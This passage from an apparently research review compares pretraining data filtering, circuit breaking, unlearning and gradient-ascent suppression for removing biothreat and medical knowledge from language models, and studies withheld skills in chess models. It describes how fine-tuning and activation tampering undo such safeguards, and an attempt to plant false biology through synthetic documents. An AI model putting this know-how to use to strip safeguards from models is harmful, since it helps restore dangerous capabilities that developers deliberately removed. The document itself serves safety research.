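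Before any fine-tuning, the two approaches performed about equally, with circuit breaking slightly better on the multiple-choice test and filtering slightly better on the cloze test. Circuit breaking was also more robust when the prompt contained worked examples of similar questions. But a small amount of fine-tuning returned the circuit-breaking models to the baseline's level, and O'Brien and colleagues put filtering's advantage under fine-tuning at more than a factor of ten.

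The difference was even clearer when the team fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia articles unrelated to the forget domain. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology test did not change. This fits the idea that circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the weights. Many people fine-tune open models for ordinary purposes and could remove such a safeguard by accident.

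Filtering did worse in one tampering test, which disturbed the models' internal activations directly. The disturbance raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their cloze scores, and the team suspects that it brought out general test-taking tricks. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models helped in this test and when the prompt included worked examples, but made little difference elsewhere.

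It is harder to say how much protection 300 million tokens represents. O'Brien and colleagues call it "not a very large amount" and say that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think obtaining the text may be the real obstacle, because making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. They offer no measurement of this, and they note that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a collection relates to its effect.

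The conference version adds a check on whether the fine-tuning text was a demanding test of the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the WMDP papers with the documents that their own filter had scored highest and removed, and these restored less of the tested knowledge for the same number of tokens. This is reassuring about the main result, but the WMDP papers had an advantage because the test questions were written from that collection. The sample was also under 2 per cent of what the weak filter had removed from midtraining, and the team expects the difference between the two kinds of text to shrink for someone who had all of it.

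Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, re-tested the released unfiltered and strong-filter models. They found that the gap in tamper resistance could disappear or reverse with no change in what either model knew, so they doubt that missing knowledge explains it. Their test was far shorter than the original and used three seeds, so it does not show what would happen over 10,000 steps. It also does not challenge the gap between the models before fine-tuning, which is better supported than the gap in resistance.

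### Information supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested how much filtering limits a user who already has the relevant text. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of WMDP's papers. The closed-book version gives a model only the question, while the open-book version also includes the abstract, which contains the answer.

The filtered models scored close to chance on closed-book questions. When given an abstract to read, they scored slightly below the baseline, perhaps because background knowledge helps a model understand the abstract. Filtered models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, since circuit breaking acts on the topic wherever it appears. But when the team both fine-tuned the models and supplied text, every defence failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking.

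I think the open-book result is less damaging than it first seems. The test supplies exactly the right passage, so it mostly measures reading and is weak evidence of whether a model could find scattered sources or notice an error in them. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person with a search tool could look up the same material without the model. They also see an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. The company could give vetted users a model connected to a database of sensitive papers and give everyone else the same model without the database.

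### The attempt to teach false biology

A model that has learned wrong facts about a subject might resist relearning it even more than a model that lacks the subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two altered versions of the WMDP papers. One changed technical details in ways a non-expert would not notice, and the other replaced most of the content with garbled references to high-school cell biology. They mixed each version into the midtraining text of a strongly filtered model.

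The false text did not work. It slightly slowed the models' learning of the subject during fine-tuning, as measured by multiple-choice questions, but on the other tests it brought no improvement and often raised the scores. The researchers had not expected this, because Anthropic's alignment team had earlier reported successfully changing a model's beliefs with synthetic documents.

They offer two explanations. They had rewritten each paper separately, so the false claims differed from one document to the next, and a model would have had no consistent false picture to learn. The rewritten papers also still read like biology, which may have taught the models enough of the field's vocabulary and style to guess better on the test.

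Under the second explanation, text full of errors can raise a WMDP-Bio score because part of the score measures familiarity with how biologists write. Part of the drop after filtering may then be a loss of that familiarity. Asking models to explain or apply what they know would help separate it from a loss of knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues measured biothreat knowledge only with multiple-choice questions and their cloze versions.

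## Medical text removed by token and by document

Chen and colleagues' baseline was too weak to show large effects, and O'Brien and colleagues tested only one model size. Rathi and Radford avoided both limits by filtering medical text, which small models can learn. Medical text is plentiful and harmless, public exams cover it, and a model with a few hundred million parameters already predicts it well enough for a filter's effect to show in the loss. They trained models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens.

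The training text was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. In early experiments, even 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on the ordinary FineWeb collection did poorly on medical tests, so a filter would have had little medical ability to remove. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute. The largest therefore trained on about 36 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for O'Brien and colleagues' models.

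The filter's definition of medicine is based mostly on the exams planned for the study. It covers symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, drugs, human physiology, virology, immunology, neurology and medical genetics. It leaves out psychiatry, epidemiology, public health, pregnancy and the parts of biochemistry and genetics with no medical use. Much of biology stays in the corpus, including topics closely related to the removed text.

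### Masking a token and removing it

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter while her brother waited outside", and a token classifier flags only "inserted the catheter".

| Treatment | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | The whole sentence | Every word |
| Loss masking | The whole sentence | Every word except "inserted the catheter" |
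| Token removal | The nurse ■ ■ ■ while her brother waited outside | Every word except the hidden ones |
| Document filter, page flagged | Nothing | Nothing |
| Document filter, page cleared | The whole sentence | Every word |

Loss masking sets the loss to zero wherever the next token is flagged, so the model isn't trained to predict "catheter" after "inserted the". But "catheter" is still in the input when the model predicts the next word, "while", and updates from that prediction can change how the model processes "catheter". The model may therefore form a usable internal representation of a term it was never trained to produce.

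Token removal blocks this route by also replacing each flagged token with a placeholder. The drawback is that the model has to predict "while" after a placeholder, so it learns ordinary English from sentences with missing tokens.

Rathi and Radford had reason to think that short passages matter. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents. A document filter set to remove French pages would have left those phrases in.

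### Labelling single tokens

Documents are fairly easy to label because a capable model can read each one and judge its subject, but single tokens are harder. Rathi and Radford got token labels from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a language model's internal activations as a long list of features, most of them inactive on any given token. Many features respond to one recognisable theme, such as infections or kitchen equipment.

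They used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which descriptions were medical. After they dropped features whose descriptions fitted badly, 600 medical features remained. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were four or more standard deviations above their average on it. They required two because broad health features also fire on text outside their definition of medicine, such as biochemistry. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until no new tokens were added, so the words "insert the" could be labelled along with "catheter".

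Running a nine-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used these labels to train a classifier that needs less. It combines two small language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, because only the surrounding words show whether "virus" is a medical or a computing term. The score is a weighted sum of their activations. On web text, the classifier's F1 was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built the same way on ModernBERT-Large, the model O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned to judge documents.

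The document classifier, built on the same pair of models, had a higher F1 of 0.941 but was the worse filter. Its F1 is calculated over whole documents, so keeping a gardening page with two paragraphs on tetanus counts as correct, even though those paragraphs stay in the training data. Classifier errors weaken both filters considerably, although a stricter threshold can make up for some of them.

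### Why token filtering costs less biology

To compare token and document filtering directly, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models and set each classifier's threshold so that the filter removed between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. They measured loss on PubMed articles for medicine and on bioRxiv articles (papers posted before peer review) for the neighbouring subject, biology. At any given level of medical loss, the models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology than those trained with document filtering. This held across the whole range, so it matters little that each setting had only one run.

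Most of the advantage of filtering by token comes from how medical words are spread over web pages. Only about 23 per cent of documents had no medical tokens, according to the token classifier. The document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were labelled medical.

For example, in a corpus of 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each, the document filter would delete 18 documents, removing 9,000 medical tokens and 9,000 others. At least 59 of the remaining documents would still contain some medical text. If that text averages 5 per cent of each document, about 2,950 medical tokens stay in the corpus. The document filter can remove them only by deleting more documents, which on average loses 950 other tokens for every 50 medical ones. A token filter can remove the 50 and keep the 950, except where it misclassifies tokens.

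Many of the 9,000 other tokens are words like "however", whose loss hardly matters. But pages about disease also explain cells, organs and genes, so a disproportionate share of what the document filter removes is biology.

The test text somewhat favored the token filter. After removing off-topic documents from the medical and biology test sets, Rathi and Radford also used the autoencoder labels to remove off-topic tokens. The medical loss is therefore measured on the kind of token the token classifier had learned to find, and medical knowledge that the labelling method overlooks is neither filtered nor tested.

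### From a loss gap to a factor of 7,000

Effective compute slowdown turns a gap in loss into an amount of compute. On logarithmic axes, the medical losses of Rathi and Radford's unfiltered models fall close to a straight line, so over this range the baseline loss *L* follows

*L* ∝ *C*^(−α),

where *C* is compute and α is the steepness of the line. If a filtered model used compute *C*_f and the baseline line reaches the same loss at *C*_b, the slowdown is *C*_f / *C*_b.

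*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses the same accounting in the opposite direction to measure how much compute a better method saves. Replacing a widely used rule for balancing model size and data with a better one was equivalent to using 1.75 to 4 times as much compute.

The slowdown on medical text grew with model size for both kinds of filter. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. Every model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so training compute rises with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 therefore means that the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million.

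The smallest baseline in the series had 61 million parameters, and the largest used about 900 times as much compute. The 30-fold slowdown is therefore based on a point between baselines that the researchers trained, while the 7,000-fold slowdown apparently depends on extending the line below the smallest one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such an extension. In the scaling law it describes, loss falls towards a floor that no amount of compute can lower. Only the part above the floor follows a straight line, so a plot of the whole loss gets steeper towards small models. If medical text has such a floor, a straight extension puts the matching baseline at too little compute, and the true slowdown is less than 7,000-fold.

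The conversion also magnifies differences because α is small. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimated it at about 0.054 for general text. With that value, a loss 10 per cent above the baseline converts to a slowdown of nearly 6. The document filter's slowdown of 30 corresponds to a loss 20 per cent above the baseline, and the token filter's slowdown of 7,000 to a loss 61 per cent above it. The token filter's advantage is therefore roughly threefold in extra loss but more than two-hundredfold in compute. The percentages and the threefold figure are only illustrative, because the medical curve in these small models may well have a different slope.

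Some of the extra loss may also come from vocabulary. A word that the filter nearly always hides is almost never the right answer during training, while every other prediction pushes its probability down. The trained model would then give the word a very low probability even where simple grammar is enough to predict it, which would raise the loss on a medical paper more than ignorance of medicine alone.

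In models of up to 521 million parameters, loss masking was about ten times less effective when it started 40 per cent of the way through pretraining than when it started at the beginning. A developer who filtered only the last part of the corpus would therefore lose most of the benefit.

### Exams and health questions

Before testing their largest models on exam questions, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned them on 122,000 general multiple-choice questions to teach them the format. All the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, one made of questions from Indian medical entrance exams and one modelled on the US licensing exam. On other subjects the filtered models matched the baseline, except that token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. Cloze evaluation gave similar results.

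Exam scores differ little between the two kinds of filter because the document-filtered model was already close to guessing. The token-filtered models had almost no room to do worse, although they did score lower on the US exam and on the medical subjects in MMLU. On these tests, a 30-fold slowdown lowers scores nearly as much as a 7,000-fold one. A larger model would probably know enough medicine even after document filtering for the difference to show in its scores.

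The effect of filtering was clearer in open-ended answers. The researchers fine-tuned the models to chat and asked them common health questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged each answer for relevance, correctness and fluent English. According to the paper's text, the token-filtered models scored a quarter of the baseline on relevance and fluency and a tenth on correctness, but the chart's caption gives a third and as little as a twentieth. Document filtering did less damage. The filtered models showed no large drop on general instructions, though that comparison used a single seed.

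In the printed answers to a question about how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food. The document-filtered model also described food poisoning but included some false causes. The loss-masked model attributed botulism to bullying and social media, and the token-removal model wrote about cell division. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models gave advice about low temperatures.

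These models have lost the ordinary meanings of medical words, a more basic loss than failing a licensing exam. This is strong evidence that the knowledge is missing, but a company could not release a chat model that answers health questions this way. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested whether such models can learn to decline medical questions.

### Filtering against unlearning

Rathi and Radford compared filtering with a post-hoc unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which trains a finished model so that medical text produces activations pointing in a random direction while activations for other text stay close to what they were. They applied RMU to unfiltered models, then fine-tuned these and the filtered models on PubMed articles until each reached the unfiltered baseline's loss.

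At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU, while loss masking took 3 times as many and token removal took 13 times as many. Before fine-tuning, RMU had by far the highest medical loss, about three times that of the token-removal model. Most of that loss disappeared within a couple of fine-tuning steps, so a high loss before fine-tuning is a poor guide to how long that loss will last.

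Document filtering therefore has only a modest advantage over unlearning here, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering outperformed circuit breaking by more than a factor of ten. The two experiments differ in subject, size, unlearning method and measure. Rathi and Radford's best-F1 threshold also probably let through more target documents than O'Brien and colleagues' stricter threshold.

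### Training against medical text as well

The documents that a filter removes normally go unused. Glarou and Jaggi used some of them as a negative training signal, in a method they call DETER. They trained models of 113 million, 224 million, 521 million and 1.03 billion parameters, with the same corpus, definition of medicine and architecture as Rathi and Radford.

The researchers used a document classifier to rank the corpus by medical content, then removed the top-ranked documents, up to 20 per cent of all tokens. On a labelled test set, this cutoff caught 99 per cent of medical documents with 45 per cent precision. The threshold with the best F1 score would have missed 15 per cent of medical documents. They used the highest-ranked quarter of the removed text, which was almost purely medical, as the suppression set.

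Pretraining then ran on the remaining text, interrupted once every 50 steps by a gradient ascent step on a batch from the suppression set. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights in the reverse of the usual direction, making the actual next token less likely. These steps used five times the normal learning rate, or three times for the largest model, and added about 2 per cent to the compute.

Optimizers, the algorithms that update the weights, keep running averages of past updates. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for learning and for suppression. Using shared averages instead raised medical loss much more before fine-tuning, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared in the first few fine-tuning steps, and sharing did far more damage to biology.

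| Method | Tokens to undo it, 113M model (millions) | Tokens to undo it, 1.03B model (millions) | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| Token removal | 0.16 | 0.23 | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 2.09 | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

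*"Tokens to undo it" means PubMed tokens needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed text. The last three columns give the change in loss against the unfiltered model at 1.03 billion parameters, before fine-tuning.*

At the largest size, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one after 0.10 million tokens of PubMed text, and the suppressed model did so after 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The ratio was 3 at the smallest size and 13.5 at 521 million parameters. It kept growing even though Glarou and Jaggi had weakened the suppression for the largest model to protect its general performance.

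The smaller amount is about as long as one book, and the larger is 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining tokens. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the filtered model caught up in about two and a half steps and the suppressed one in about fifty. A ratio with a denominator of only two or three steps is sensitive to small changes in the attack. When AdamW replaced the original optimizer in both pretraining and fine-tuning, the ratio at 113 million parameters fell from 3 to about 2.

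The suppressed model's loss on general text barely changed, but its loss on test questions rose more. On MMLU's biology questions, loss rose by 0.59 with suppression and by 0.44 with filtering alone. If the correct answers had an average probability of 40 per cent per token in the unfiltered model, these increases would lower it to 22 and 26 per cent respectively. Most of the harm to biology therefore came from the filter, which had 45 per cent precision and so removed more non-medical documents than medical ones. On general questions, loss rose by 0.16 with suppression and by 0.03 with filtering alone. RMU and token removal both harmed biology more than suppression did at this size, though not at every smaller one.

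Suppression can start later, since the filter keeps most medical text out from the beginning. At 521 million parameters, starting suppression 60 per cent of the way through pretraining raised the ratio from 13.5 to 16, but also raised the biology loss from 0.70 to 1.02. Six other methods of suppressing medical predictions, most of them gentler than gradient ascent, gave a worse trade-off in tests on the smallest model.

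### Matching PubMed loss is not the same as relearning medicine

The fine-tuning target in both papers is the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed articles. That model was trained on educational web pages and got no fine-tuning, so it had little exposure to the phrasing and layout of journal papers. A filtered model can close part of the gap just by learning that style. At 1.03 billion parameters, document filtering raised PubMed loss by only 0.21, and a few steps of learning the style could plausibly reverse that increase.

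Glarou and Jaggi's results support this reading. They tested each 521-million-parameter model on medical questions when fine-tuning had first brought its PubMed loss down to the unfiltered model's. The filtered model's excess loss on those questions had risen from 1.37 to 1.54, so fine-tuning had restored none of its ability to answer them. The suppressed model's excess loss had fallen from 5.33 to 2.32, which was still worse than the filtered model's. Its excess loss on general questions had risen from 0.28 to 0.71, so fine-tuning had also made it worse at those.

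Filtering looks less fragile in these numbers than a budget of 0.10 million tokens suggests, which fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtered models still did worse on biothreat questions after 300 million tokens. Suppression's advantage is also smaller. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their two largest models to 8 and 16 million tokens, and by the end the suppressed and token-filtered models did about equally well on medical questions. Both still did worse than the document-filtered model.

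The two papers also report different gains from removing tokens instead of whole documents. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, token removal took nearly nine times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering did, while in Glarou and Jaggi's it took about twice as much. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter was much stricter, which probably explains some of the difference, because a document filter that misses few medical pages leaves less for a token filter to improve on.

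### What medicine can stand in for

Medicine is a good proxy for comparing filtering methods because there is a lot of medical text to remove, collateral damage shows up in the closely related subject of biology, and there are tests on which small unfiltered models do measurably well. Token filtering keeps more biology than document filtering at the same medical loss. This result depends mainly on how a subject is scattered across documents, so it should carry over to any subject that often comes up in passing in documents about something else.

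The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. Medicine made up nearly a fifth of the documents in FineWeb-Edu by the document classifier's count, while text useful for building a weapon is a tiny fraction of any web corpus. That rarity could make filtering easier, because missing a few per cent of a rare subject leaves very few documents to learn from. It also makes precision harder to achieve, as does the need to pick out a small part of virology or chemistry rather than separate two broad fields like medicine and biology.

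Dangerous ability also involves more than recall. To help someone cause harm, a model would need to plan, spot mistakes and combine facts from several fields, and no model of 1.8 billion parameters does this reliably in any subject. The experiments therefore can't show whether a capable model could reconstruct missing knowledge from the biology left in its training data. Rathi and Radford suggest that the benefit of filtering might shrink again at large scale if models learn to use the few samples that slip through the filter or material supplied by a search tool. They call for experiments beyond seven billion parameters.

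They also point out that their classifier detects text about medicine, which is only a proxy for text that makes a model better at medicine. The two overlap heavily in a subject made up mostly of facts, which is probably why the proxy works so well here. For a skill that draws on general laboratory practice or careful reasoning, much of the useful text might never mention the subject, so this kind of filter would leave it in the corpus.

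## Withheld skills in chess and web-text models

To measure how much a model learns about a subject from text that never mentions it, an experimenter needs a skill with exact right answers and a corpus in which a program can find every example of that skill. Chess meets both requirements and is the main test case in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026). Marosi and Antal also trained models on Othello games, molecules written as strings of characters (SMILES notation), nested brackets and web text.

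Their chess models are ordinary language models trained on lists of moves from online games, with one token per move and no representation of the board. The main skill is replying to a check, which is an attack on the king. The player must move the king, capture the attacker or block its path. About 7 per cent of positions require such a reply. Competence is the probability the model assigns to legal replies, divided by the total probability it assigns to legal replies and to moves that leave the king under attack. A model that assigns 0.6 to legal replies and 0.2 to unsafe ones has a competence of 75 per cent.

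### Target thinning

Marosi and Antal withheld the skill by target thinning. The model still reads every move, but the loss skips some of the replies to check, so the model isn't trained to predict them. The retained fraction, *f*, is the share of these replies that stays in the loss; for example, *f* = 0.1 keeps one in ten. Rathi and Radford's loss masking works the same way on medical tokens, but thinning also lets the experimenter choose what share to keep.

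A thinned model can do badly at checks because it lacks examples or because it is a weak chess model in general. To separate these causes, the researchers compare models at the same background loss, which is the loss on held-out positions outside the thinned ones, measured in nats (natural-log units). Background loss is a good measure of general progress here, because fully supervised models (*f* = 1) had nearly the same competence at the same background loss, whatever their size or random seed.

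In models of 9.7 million parameters, keeping only 10 per cent of the replies delayed the skill. These models reached 70 per cent competence at a background loss 0.40 nats lower than the fully supervised models did, so they had to become better at the rest of chess first. Removing the same number of random targets caused no delay. Keeping every reply at a tenth of its normal weight in the loss had almost the same effect as keeping a tenth of the replies at full weight, so the delay depends on the total weight of the examples.

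### The formula for the deficit

The formula uses odds, the probability of a legal reply divided by the probability of an unsafe one. A competence of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 2.2, and are measured in logits.

Marosi and Antal assume that the model's prediction at a check is a weighted average of two sources. The skill's own examples have weight *f*, and they contain only legal replies. The rest of the corpus has a fixed weight and recommends a mixture of legal and unsafe moves, because in most positions a player can ignore the king. Raising *f* therefore adds to the legal side of the odds and leaves the unsafe side unchanged, which makes the odds a straight line between two extremes:

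odds(*f*) = *f* × odds(1) + (1 − *f*) × odds(0).

Here odds(1) belongs to a fully supervised model and odds(0) to a never-supervised model, which has none of the skill's targets in its loss. Both must have the same background loss. The next step defines corpus support, *t*, by

*t* / (1 + *t*) = odds(0) / odds(1).

Dividing the first equation by odds(1) and substituting gives

odds(*f*) / odds(1) = (*f* + *t*) / (1 + *t*),

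so the log-odds of the skill change by ln[(*f* + *t*) / (1 + *t*)], which is negative whenever *f* is below 1. Corpus support is the part of the skill that the rest of the corpus teaches, in units of what the skill's own examples add. With *t* = 0.15, the other positions are worth as much as 15 per cent of the replies to check.

### Why the deficit widens

In the chess models, corpus support fell from about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 nats to about 0.015 at 1.85 nats. For a model that keeps 3 per cent of the replies, the formula gives

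ln[(0.03 + 0.15) / 1.15] = ln 0.157 = −1.85

at the first point and

ln[(0.03 + 0.015) / 1.015] = ln 0.044 = −3.12

at the second. An invented position shows what this does to probabilities. Suppose the fully supervised model's odds of a legal reply there rise from 9 to 1 to 90 to 1 as it improves.

| Retained fraction | Fall in log-odds, *t* = 0.15 | Competence | Fall in log-odds, *t* = 0.015 | Competence |
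|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 78% | 1.17 | 97% |
| 0.03 | 1.85 | 58% | 3.12 | 80% |
| 0 | 2.04 | 54% | 4.21 | 57% |

The model with 3 per cent of the replies improves from 58 to 80 per cent, yet its deficit in log-odds grows. Corpus support is a ratio, and it falls because the skill's own examples improve performance much more over time than the other positions do. Between 2.8 and 1.85 nats, the average odds of the fully supervised chess model rose fivefold, while those of the never-supervised model rose only 1.5-fold. As *t* approaches zero, the deficit at *f* = 0.03 levels off at ln 0.03, or −3.51, but at *f* = 0 it has no such limit.

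The formula applies to a single position. A score averaged over many positions moves only 0.55 to 0.67 times as far, because positions where the model is already almost sure to succeed or fail hardly change. The falls of 1.85 and 3.12 logits would therefore lower the overall competence score by roughly 1.0 to 1.2 and 1.7 to 2.1, respectively.

### How well it predicts

The formula, which has no parameters fitted to the thinned models, predicted their deficits with a root-mean-square error of 0.039 logits for 15 models of 9.7 million parameters and 0.089 logits for four models of 64 million parameters. Without corpus support, the formula predicts a deficit of ln *f*, and its errors were 0.92 and 1.59 logits, respectively.

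But the formula needs a trained model at each extreme before it can predict what happens in between, since *t* comes from the never-supervised model. The derivation gives each position its own corpus support, but the predictions use one average value at each background loss. With separate values, the errors rose to 0.20 and 0.32 logits. Noise in the estimates for single positions might explain this, or the formula might describe the average better than it describes how a model handles any particular check.

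The formula did worse outside chess. For five skills in Othello, SMILES, nested brackets and web text, the error without fitting was between 0.26 and 0.80 logits. For a sixth, closing certain brackets, it was 1.7 logits, more than a fivefold error in the odds. When the researchers fitted both *t* and the averaging factor at each background loss, the errors fell to between 0.10 and 0.42 logits. This shows that the deficits have the general shape the formula predicts, but a formula with two free parameters at every point is much easier to fit.

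The delay hardly depended on model size, which may be the more useful result for developers. Keeping 10 per cent of the replies delayed the chess skill by 0.29 to 0.49 nats in models from 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters. Delays measured in small models could therefore predict those in larger ones. For six thinned skills in 7-billion-parameter web-text models, delays predicted from models of up to a billion parameters were off by 0.058 nats on average.

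"Delay" understates the effect of heavier thinning, though. Of 85 thinned chess models, 35 never reached 75 per cent competence during training, and nobody knows how much more training they would have needed.

### Chess models that never read a check

Target thinning leaves the replies to check in the input, where a model might still learn from them indirectly. The researchers therefore also trained models only on games without a check, about 9 per cent of the total, and tested them at the first check in each of 1,704 new games.

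| Model | Probability on legal replies | Played move ranked first among legal replies | Legal move preferred on both boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7M, games without a check | 45% | 65% | 65% |
| 9.7M, fully supervised | 85% | 68% | 93% |
| 163M, games without a check | 52% | 68% | 78% |
| 163M, fully supervised | 90% | 70% | 97% |

The abstract's claim that such a model ranked the legal responses almost as well as a normal one is based on the middle column. That column ignores illegal replies and shows how often the model's highest-ranked legal move was the one the player chose. Much of this skill is ordinary chess judgement, which a model can learn well from games without a check, and simply ranking the legal moves by how common they are gets 40 per cent.

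The last column is a better test of the skill itself. It uses pairs of positions with the same two quiet moves, where one move is legal only on the first board and the other only on the second. A model that ignores the board scores zero. The models trained without checks scored 65 to 78 per cent, so they had learned something about attacked kings from games without checks. The range was 57 to 72 per cent when each game could contribute to only one pair. These models still gave about half of their probability to illegal moves, which is a large gap in such a basic skill.

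The inference probably comes from related positions. Even in a game without a check, players never move the king onto an attacked square or uncover an attack on it. When the researchers also dropped the targets on boards where a move could expose the king, estimated corpus support fell by 63 per cent, whereas dropping random positions lowered it roughly in proportion to the share dropped. A filter that also removes related text would therefore hold a skill back more, but it would hurt performance in the retain domain. Corpus support should be far higher for a subject that most documents touch on, such as how people behave.

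The rest of the skill was quite fragmented. After the smallest model was given 3,072 examples of replies to a knight's check, which a player can never block, its probability of a legal reply to new knight checks rose from 57 to 90 per cent. Where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell slightly, from 39 to 35 per cent. Examples of blocks raised it to 89 per cent. With one run for each kind of example, the small changes mean little, but the large ones suggest that replying to check is several skills.

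### The cost of regaining a skill

Marosi and Antal then put the withheld targets back into the loss at various points in training. They counted the tokens a model needed to regain a skill to a fixed level after the targets returned, as a percentage of the tokens a model of the same size needed from scratch. In chess, a model reached that level when it put 60 per cent of its probability on legal replies.

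From the most advanced checkpoints (saved copies of the model), models needed between 0.10 and 0.78 per cent as many tokens to learn the withheld skill as they did from scratch. In one set of runs, a 64-million-parameter model needed about 110 million tokens from scratch and fewer than 300,000 from its last checkpoint. These figures leave out a short warm-up that restores the optimizer's running averages and contains no replies to check. Including the warm-up raises the range to between 3.1 and 7.5 per cent. The lower range measures how many examples the model needs, while the higher one measures the total training required.

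A trained network might learn any new rule faster than an untrained one, so the researchers added a control. They scrambled the moves with one fixed permutation, which turned each reply to check into an unrelated move. Networks starting from scratch took almost exactly as long to learn this permuted rule as the true one, but trained checkpoints needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the permuted rule as for the true one.

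The last checkpoint of a 9.7-million-parameter model learned the true rule with 0.8 per cent of the tokens needed from scratch, and the permuted control rule with about 10 per cent. General training made even a meaningless rule about ten times quicker to learn, and something specific to chess made the true rule about another thirteen times quicker.

The better a model is at everything else, the fewer tokens it needs to regain a withheld skill. To measure this effect, the researchers take a model of the same size that had the targets all along and read its log-odds at the same background loss. The surplus is the number of logits by which these log-odds exceed the level to be reached. With no surplus, a model needed about 30 per cent of the from-scratch tokens in chess and 24 per cent in web text. Each logit of surplus cut the share needed about 13-fold in chess, 8-fold in web text and fourfold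 in SMILES. On the fitted chess line, the share is about 2.2 per cent with one logit of surplus and 0.17 per cent with two.

When the targets were restored before a model's background loss had fallen far enough, the model did not learn the skill immediately. It learned the skill at about the same background loss as a model that had the targets throughout training.

The model's score on the withheld skill was a poor predictor of how much training it would take to restore the skill. Among models that scored near the floor, the logit distance ranked 85 per cent of pairs correctly by the training needed, while the score ranked 53 per cent correctly, which is close to chance. A SMILES model trained without the digits that close rings in a molecule gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. Two updates after those digits returned as training targets, the probability was 0.36. A test score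 near zero on a filtered subject is therefore poor evidence that the subject would be hard to restore.

Withholding a skill still worked better than removing it afterwards. Never-supervised chess models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to regain the skill as models that had learned it and then lost it, either through unlearning or through further training without the targets. Models unlearned by gradient ascent returned to 81 to 91 per cent competence within 12 updates that contained no targets from checks. For subject–verb agreement in web text, the ratio was only 0.8 to 2.7, partly because the removal methods had not fully erased the skill. Chess models that had kept 3 per cent of the replies needed only a quarter as much training after the targets returned as models that had kept none.

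### Capitals and filtered documents at 7 billion parameters

The largest models have 7 billion parameters and were trained on web text. In one experiment, the researchers kept only 30 per cent of the targets that name a country's capital. The formula's predictions differed from the measured deficits by 0.14 logits, compared with 0.61 for a prediction without corpus support. The measured deficits differed by 0.31 logits between the two seeds, so this test could not have shown a closer fit. The experiment tested only one retained fraction, and in one seed the prediction without corpus support was more accurate at the lowest background losses.

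The researchers also trained models with none of the capital targets, then restored the targets from each of six checkpoints. From the last checkpoint, the models learned the skill with 1.8 per cent of the tokens needed from scratch in one seed and 1.1 per cent in the other. From the two checkpoints before it, they needed between 11 and 22 per cent. From the three earliest, neither model reached the same level of skill within about 590 million tokens. Learning to match each country with another country's capital took more tokens than learning the real capitals, 12 times as many from the last checkpoint and 1.3 times as many from scratch.

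In runs closer to a real safety filter, the researchers removed whole documents about astronomy, documents with code in the Rust programming language, and documents in Chinese. These made up 0.53, 0.22 and 0.15 per cent of the corpus, respectively. A classifier did most of the filtering, and the researchers used their own labels to remove what it missed, so they could precisely control how much of this material remained. They then continued training on the unfiltered corpus and measured how often the models correctly predicted tokens that require knowledge of the subject.

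| Subject | Parameters | Accuracy, filtered | Accuracy, unfiltered | Tokens to close half the gap, relative to training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 300M | 33% | 46% | 1.9% |
| Rust | 300M | 45% | 70% | 4.8% |
| Chinese | 300M | 34% | 43% | more than 5.9% |
| Rust | 7B | 52% | 76% | 2.1% |

*The 300M models read no documents labelled as belonging to the subject. The 7B model read 3 per cent of the Rust text.*

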